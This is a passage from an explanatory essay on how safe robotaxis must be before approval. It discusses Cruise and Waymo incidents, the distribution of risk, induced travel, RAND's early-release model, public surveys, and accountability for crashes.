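Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the case if the company breaks the terms, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2025 because Cruise had recalled the software and gone out of business. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) lists five collisions between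 Cruise cars and pedestrians. Three caused injuries, and the cars had tried to avoid all five.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the street between her car and a large SUV, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo had been travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

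*Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (Santa Monica Next, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. A car at 6 mph has about one-eighth of the energy it has at 17 mph, so the braking probably prevented a much worse injury. *Skeptic* reports that, in Waymo's simulation, a human driver would probably have hit her at a higher speed.

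That comparison is useful, but it may not show whether the car was cautious enough for its surroundings, which is what NHTSA wants to know. The agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby at drop-off time. If the simulated driver also starts at 17 mph, the simulation compares only braking and does not account for the possibility that a careful driver would already have slowed down. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause of this crash either, and NHTSA has announced no outcome.

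Skeptic argues that cases like this one frighten people because they are vivid, while ordinary crashes caused by human drivers get little news coverage. Headlines are therefore a poor basis for estimating accident rates. Investigators still need to study individual cases, because a fault in one car is probably present in thousands.

### Who gets hurt

A lower total can hide an increase for one group. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine software that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. If one in five of the dead are pedestrians at first, the numbers might be:

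| | Deaths with people driving | Deaths with software driving |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 10 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

People in vehicles would be much safer, but partly because the software would shift risk onto people who never chose to use it. Rejecting it outright would result in 50 more deaths, but a regulator could require the company to address the pedestrian deaths before expanding.

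Waymo's injury record does not show this pattern, since its reductions are larger for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists than for crashes as a whole. Deaths are much harder to check group by group. If pedestrians are a fifth of road deaths, showing that software kills fewer of them than human drivers do would take about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death, five times the distance needed for all deaths.

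Some shifts in risk would be hard to notice. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) gives the example of software that leaves more room behind vehicles that would make a collision more severe. Over time, a larger share of its crashes could involve smaller, cheaper cars, whose owners may have lower incomes, even though the programmers would have intended only to make crashes less harmful. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends comparing total deaths and also checking how risk is distributed, particularly whether it rises for vulnerable road users.

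Risks can also differ between neighbourhoods. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents (15%) reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The Tenderloin also has some of the city's busiest emergency services, so an analyst would have to compare the 15% with the district's share of emergency calls and robotaxi miles before concluding that its residents faced an unusual risk.

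Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of limits that a vehicle must meet, including limits on the risk to particular groups, instead of a single total to minimise. These limits would catch the doubling of pedestrian deaths, but if strict enough, they could also keep out software that would save lives overall.

### More travel

Extra travel can cancel the benefit of a lower accident rate, for example if cheap robotaxis lead people to take more trips. The next table shows how many crashes would happen for every 100 today if software did all the driving and its crash rate stayed the same.

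| Amount of travel | Software with 68% fewer crashes per mile | Software with 20% fewer crashes per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 32 | 80 |
| 25% more | 40 | 100 |
| Double | 64 | 160 |
| Triple | 96 | 240 |

Teoh and colleagues found a 68% reduction in Waymo's police-reportable crash rate. If travel tripled, a reduction of that size would lower the total number of crashes by only 4%. Software with a crash rate 20% lower than people's would not reduce the total at all if travel rose by a quarter.

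A tripling of travel is hypothetical, and it wouldn't cancel Waymo's reduction in crashes with serious injury or death. That would take about a nineteenfold increase. Extra trips also have value, especially for people who can't drive. A blind person who can now get to work may reasonably accept a small added risk, though pedestrians along the route would also face that risk and wouldn't get the ride.

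Travel that replaces buses and trains is a greater concern because public transport is already far safer than human driving, as Koopman and Widen point out. Lost fares could also lead to service cuts that push more people onto the roads.

### Harm without a crash

When a robotaxi can't work out what to do, it often stops. This may well prevent a crash, but it can also block an ambulance, and crash statistics would reflect only the benefit. A company could lower its crash rate by making its cars stop more readily, but cause more harm of other kinds.

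The fire department's 74 reports describe robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person, and without a similar count for human drivers, we can't tell whether robotaxis are worse. But even a small chance of harm could matter. If one in 100 such incidents caused a death (a made-up rate), 74 incidents would cause an average of about 0.7 deaths, none of which would count as a robotaxi crash. Robotaxis have also driven into closed areas, in one case dragging downed power lines along a street.

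Reducing one kind of harm can increase another. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over quickly after a collision because the city had complained about robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, a change meant to keep the streets clear contributed to the dragging.

Many cars can also stop at once without any error in their software. In August 2023, a line of Cruise cars blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach after a concert in another part of the city overloaded the phone network. A power cut in the city forced Waymo to suspend its service in December 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen after an earthquake, which could cut off power and phone service across a whole city. Fire engines would need clear streets while hundreds of cars waited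 for instructions from remote staff they couldn't reach.

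## How much safer than people is safe enough

Even if a regulator knows how often a fleet crashes and who gets hurt, it still has to decide how much safer than people the software must be before approving the fleet. There are several possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Reasoning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any improvement on people | Every prevented death counts, so delay costs lives | A small improvement is almost impossible to measure |
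| A fixed multiple, such as twice as safe | A margin allows for errors in the data | Software that just misses the target could still save lives |
| As safe as reasonably practicable | A company that can cheaply prevent a death should do so | The software might still be worse than people |
| No worse for any group | Nobody should be put at greater risk to make others safer | A strict version could block software that saves lives overall |

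Software that halved road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths would pass the first two tests and fail the last. Whether it passed the third would depend on how hard the problem was to fix.

The best-known official version of the first threshold comes from the ethics commission of Germany's transport ministry. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, explain that the commission's 2017 rules allow licensing only if automated driving promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and accepted risks that technology can't remove as long as the balance stayed positive. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a stricter version that compares the software with a person driving a state-of-the-art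 car.

Requiring software to be a fixed number of times safer than people is a simple rule, but it is hard to justify. *Is a Bad Self-Driving Car Still Better Than a Human Driver?* (Low, 2017), a reposted Slate article, reports that in 2017 the head of NHTSA wanted driverless cars to be twice as safe as people. That rule would reject software that cut deaths by 40%, even though such software could save up to 14,700 lives a year if it did all American driving.

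Britain's general safety rule is that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose a $500 sensor on each of 100,000 cars would prevent ten deaths. A regulator who thought $5 million per death prevented was a reasonable cost would require the sensor even if the cars were already far safer than human drivers. American regulators similarly look for unreasonable risks in particular features. Tesla had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs, regardless of their overall crash rate.

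A European Commission ethics report from 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. Deciding what counts as a category is difficult. If software were exactly as safe as people for each of 20 groups, and an analyst tested each group separately at the 5% level, there would be a 64% chance that at least one group looked worse off by luck.

None of these thresholds requires zero risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) warns that rules that treat safety as the absence of any risk could keep automated vehicles off the road entirely.

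### RAND's case against waiting

The most detailed argument for accepting any improvement is *The Enemy of Good*, which Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves published in 2017. They compared releasing cars that were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, by Kalra and Groves (2017), describes a model that estimates road deaths each year with and without automated cars. The user supplies the assumptions, including how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the software improves, how much people travel and how safe ordinary cars become.

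RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the 500 scenarios.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Date the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Date they do 80% of driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing driverless cars early saved more lives in the long term in every scenario Kalra and Groves tried. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, and said that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the report.

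A simplified version of the model shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose there would be 37,000 road deaths every year without the software, and that its share of driving and its safety both improve in a straight line between RAND's dates. The lives saved each year are then

37,000 × the software's share of driving × its reduction in deaths.

Added together through 2070, these come to about 780,000 lives saved by early release and 400,000 by waiting. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumes that travel grows, but the ratio is about the same. Early release saves only 53,000 of the 780,000 before 2035, while the software is still improving. Most of the benefit comes later, because the cars already do 30% of driving by the time they become very safe.

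The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Lives saved by early release | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's dates | 780,000 | 400,000 |
| Deployment adds no learning, so the software is 90% safer only in 2040 either way | 760,000 | 400,000 |
| Testing alone makes the software 90% safer by 2035, so the wait ends then | 780,000 | 530,000 |
| The same, and people adopt the late cars within 10 years | 780,000 | 800,000 |
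| Early crashes slow adoption, which takes 80 years instead of 40 | 410,000 | 400,000 |
| Early crashes lead to a ban from 2025 to 2045, and adoption starts again from zero | 210,000 | 400,000 |
| Companies stop improving the software once they can sell it | 90,000 | 400,000 |

Early release has an advantage even if companies learn nothing from deployment, because it gives people a 20-year head start in adopting the cars. Waiting does about as well only if the software improves quickly without wide use and people then adopt it very fast. Kalra and Groves also found that the policies could be roughly equal if the software improved fast without deployment, but they considered such improvement implausible.

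Public reaction is a bigger threat to RAND's conclusion. In this model, a ban starting in 2025 would have to last more than about ten years for waiting to have been the better choice. Kalra herself warned that a backlash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. But waiting wouldn't remove that risk, because cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of all driving would still be involved in about 3,000 deaths a year.

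So far, one company's failure hasn't stopped the others. California suspended Cruise's permits after the 2023 dragging, but Waymo has done most of its driving since then. The United States doesn't require federal approval before a car goes on sale, so a strict federal threshold hasn't held the industry back either. Waymo's cars still drive only about one in every 16,000 American miles, whereas in the simplified model, automated cars do 12% of driving by 2026. Cost, engineering and local permission probably explain more of the delay than the choice between requiring cars to be 10% or 90% safer than people.

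RAND's reasoning is also specific to roads, where human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year. Far fewer people die in airliners, so waiting for better evidence before replacing pilots would lose many fewer lives.

In the model, software that is 50% more dangerous than people at release but 90% safer by 2035 would cause about 1,800 extra deaths in roughly its first five years. It would still save about 760,000 lives overall by 2070, nearly twice as many as waiting would. Anyone who cares only about total lives saved would have to consider releasing software that is more dangerous than people. Koopman and Widen object that this exposes people to more risk now in the hope that the technology will mature.

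### What people say they want

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Some were asked whether they could accept certain levels of risk from human-driven traffic, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and others were asked about self-driving traffic. The researchers then compared the levels of risk that the same share of each group would accept.

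In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and compared the results with the Chinese data. These are the average multiples by which self-driving cars had to be safer.

| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Researchers inferred that people want cars four or five times as safe by fitting curves to survey answers about very small risks, which many people find hard to judge. The participants also rejected the risks they already live with. Half of the South Koreans would accept about one death per 100,000 people a year from human drivers, but the actual rate was 8.5. A regulator who based a legal limit on such answers would have to ban human driving as well.

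The researchers also asked 273 South Korean students how willing they would be to ride in a taxi described as being as safe as the average driver. On a ten-point scale, willingness averaged 6.1 if the taxi had a human driver and 4.6 if it was self-driving. Another 120 students considered a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. Their willingness averaged 5.6, which was not significantly different from the average for the human driver, but they still felt more fear than the students who considered the human driver.

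American surveys found even more resistance to a small improvement. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 people in total. In the first, only 11% of the 873 people asked about a self-driving car said they would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who thought they were safer drivers demanded safer cars.

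The scale in that study didn't let anyone say they were worse than average. In the second study, 896 people instead ranked themselves against other drivers, and the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them.

The third study tested whether correcting this overconfidence would lower people's demands. The researchers told about half of 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves. On average, those participants ranked themselves at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and they demanded less of a human taxi driver but no less of a self-driving car. So overconfidence is probably not the main reason people want more from software.

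Newer surveys give mixed results. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports how British respondents' willingness to use a vehicle depended on how it compared with a competent and careful driver.

| Safety of the vehicle | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

In this survey, a slight improvement satisfied more than half of the respondents, perhaps partly because the benchmark was a careful driver, which is more demanding than an average one and closer to how people see themselves. In a separate British survey from February 2025, support for introducing automated vehicles widely almost doubled if they cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% instead of leaving them unchanged.

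Other surveys suggest that evidence of safety won't persuade everyone. YouGov found that 85% of 1,000 British adults would choose a taxi with a human driver if the price and convenience were the same as for a driverless one. In an American poll described in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 32% would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* reports that U.S. drivers have become more comfortable with fully automated trains but less comfortable with robotaxis.

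Waymo's safety record already meets some of the demands in the earlier surveys. Its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers when measured by injury crashes, or 3.4 times as safe under the stricter benchmark for San Francisco. Waymo hasn't yet shown the same advantage for deaths. People can't be expected to respond to figures they have never seen, but the surveys suggest that meeting a numerical target won't automatically win public trust.

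### Bias and good reasons for asking for more

People can demand a safety margin without being prejudiced against machines. A sober driver may already be safer than a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver, and would then be sensible to refuse to ride in it.

Uncertainty is another good reason to require a margin. Suppose a fleet has 20 deaths over a distance in which people would have had 22. That is 9% fewer deaths, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% fewer to 40% more. Over the same distance, the whole interval would show an improvement only if the fleet had 12 deaths or fewer, a reduction of at least about 45%. The risk that one fault affects every car justifies a further margin, because that risk may not appear in the fleet's record at all.

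A safety margin meant to cover uncertainty should shrink as the evidence improves. Someone who demands the same margin after a billion miles as after a million either has another objection or is biased. Shariff and colleagues asked people to choose the lowest level of safety they would accept in a self-driving car, as if its true safety were known. Uncertainty about the car's record therefore shouldn't have raised their answers, unless they doubted that anyone could measure its safety.

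Studies differ on whether people blame machines more harshly than humans. In an experiment with 2,647 people, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (*Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*) found that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers when they had no details of the accident. Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame?*, 2025) found that blame depended on whether the person or machine had broken a norm, and was no harsher for machines. People may assume the worst about software when they know little, which is a good argument for publishing detailed crash investigations.

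Attitudes also depend on what people compare the software with. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that researchers usually ask how risky people find automated vehicles and seldom ask how risky they find the human drivers around them. It cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did.

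Some people object for reasons other than safety. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a University of California San Diego study, published in March 2026, that analysed 4,631 American adults' answers to a Pew Research Center survey. *Americans don't just fear driverless cars will crash* (2026) reports that about 85% expected job losses in ride-hailing and delivery. Someone can prefer a human driver for that reason and still understand the accident rate correctly.

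People can refuse a robotaxi for any reason, but a legal safety threshold needs a better justification because it also stops people who would be glad to ride.

### Koopman's case that beating the average is not enough

Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should cause less harm than people, but consider this only one of several requirements. They also want cars that:

- do not shift risk onto vulnerable groups;
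- almost never drive negligently;
- meet the industry's own safety standards;
- have no particular feature that is unreasonably dangerous;
- come with clear arrangements for who is responsible.

Koopman and Widen argue that good safety equipment can hide the effect of bad software. Suppose average cars have 100 crashes over some distance. Over the same distance, a new model with automatic emergency braking has 80 when people drive it and 90 when its automation is on. The company could truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than average, even though switching on the automation increases crashes by about 13%. Koopman and Widen cite an adjusted estimate by Noah Goodall that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off.

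They argue that courts judge negligence by what a driver did in a particular case. A person who has saved 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They imagine software that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. Few people would excuse those deaths because of the lower overall toll, especially if the company could fix the fault.

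They also want a company's cars to have a better record than human drivers on both the crashes they cause and all the crashes they are in. Counting all crashes prevents a company from dismissing collisions that its cars didn't cause but could have avoided by driving defensively. Waymo passes both tests, according to the rough estimates from the IIHS data, but its failures to stop for school buses would count against it under the negligence requirement.

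The main weakness of a long list is that a car could fail one item and still save many lives. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that limiting risk transfer may reduce the technology's benefits. For a fault like the one involving stop signs, a regulator can often avoid this trade-off by ordering a repair and restricting the cars until it is done. When nobody knows how to fix the problem, the choice is much harder and depends partly on how many people would die without the software.

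### Consent, accountability and named victims

Pedestrians don't choose to share the street with experimental cars. Supporters can reply that pedestrians never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either, and that safer software reduces the risk others impose on them. This is a good reply if the software makes pedestrians safer, but not if it protects passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk. The German commission took a similar view of individual crashes, ruling that people who don't benefit from the automation shouldn't be sacrificed for those who do.

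A company can't ask every pedestrian for consent, so consent has to come through public decisions. In a UT Austin survey, three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. Local control could let residents keep test cars away from schools, but it could also let one city block cars that would make its visitors safer.

Accountability is a separate problem. In 2018 a supervised Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had tracking defects and wasn't designed to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The test driver was distracted by a phone. Investigators also found serious failings in Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. The driver received probation, and Uber settled with the victim's family.

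Koopman and Widen use this as an example of a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. The public may also blame drivers for a system's failure. In an experiment described in TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver of a partially automated car, even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid.

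The law could settle who is responsible for a crash by making the manufacturer legally responsible whenever its software drives negligently, as Koopman and Widen propose. Companies keep detailed records and can pay compensation, so victims might do better than after a crash with an uninsured driver. But compensation alone might not deter a rich company, and it is harder to decide which employee, if any, deserves punishment. These problems are more a reason to settle responsibility before deployment than to demand a lower crash rate.

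The hardest objection is that switching to software trades some lives for others. If software kills someone, the victim can be named and the family knows what happened, but the people it saves never find out. Their lives matter just as much, and a policy that ignored them because nobody could identify them would let more people die. Schneier expects that as people gain experience of deaths caused by software, they will stop treating them so differently from deaths caused by people.

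People seem to dislike harm from something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two vaccines. One failed 2% of the time, and the other failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants preferred the first, which would leave 100 more people in every 10,000 unprotected to avoid harming one. Yet society has accepted some harm from airbags in exchange for their protection. Frontal airbags saved an estimated 50,457 American lives from 1975 to 2017, while one estimate attributes 320 deaths to airbags up to the start of 2009.

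That comparison supports releasing software that is already safer than people, but it gives much less support to releasing software that is more dangerous now and may improve later. The 1,800 extra deaths in the earlier example would come first, and the benefit would depend on a forecast by companies that want to sell the cars.

Regulators can reduce this risk by demanding stronger evidence as a fleet grows. Suppose they approve software that turns out to be twice as deadly as human drivers. A fleet of 500 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cause about 0.3 extra deaths a year. If the same software did a tenth of American driving, it would cause about 3,650 extra deaths a year. Regulators could therefore let a small fleet start once tests and a safety case gave good reason to expect it to match careful drivers. The fleet could then expand only as its record on injuries, and eventually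 on deaths, confirmed this.
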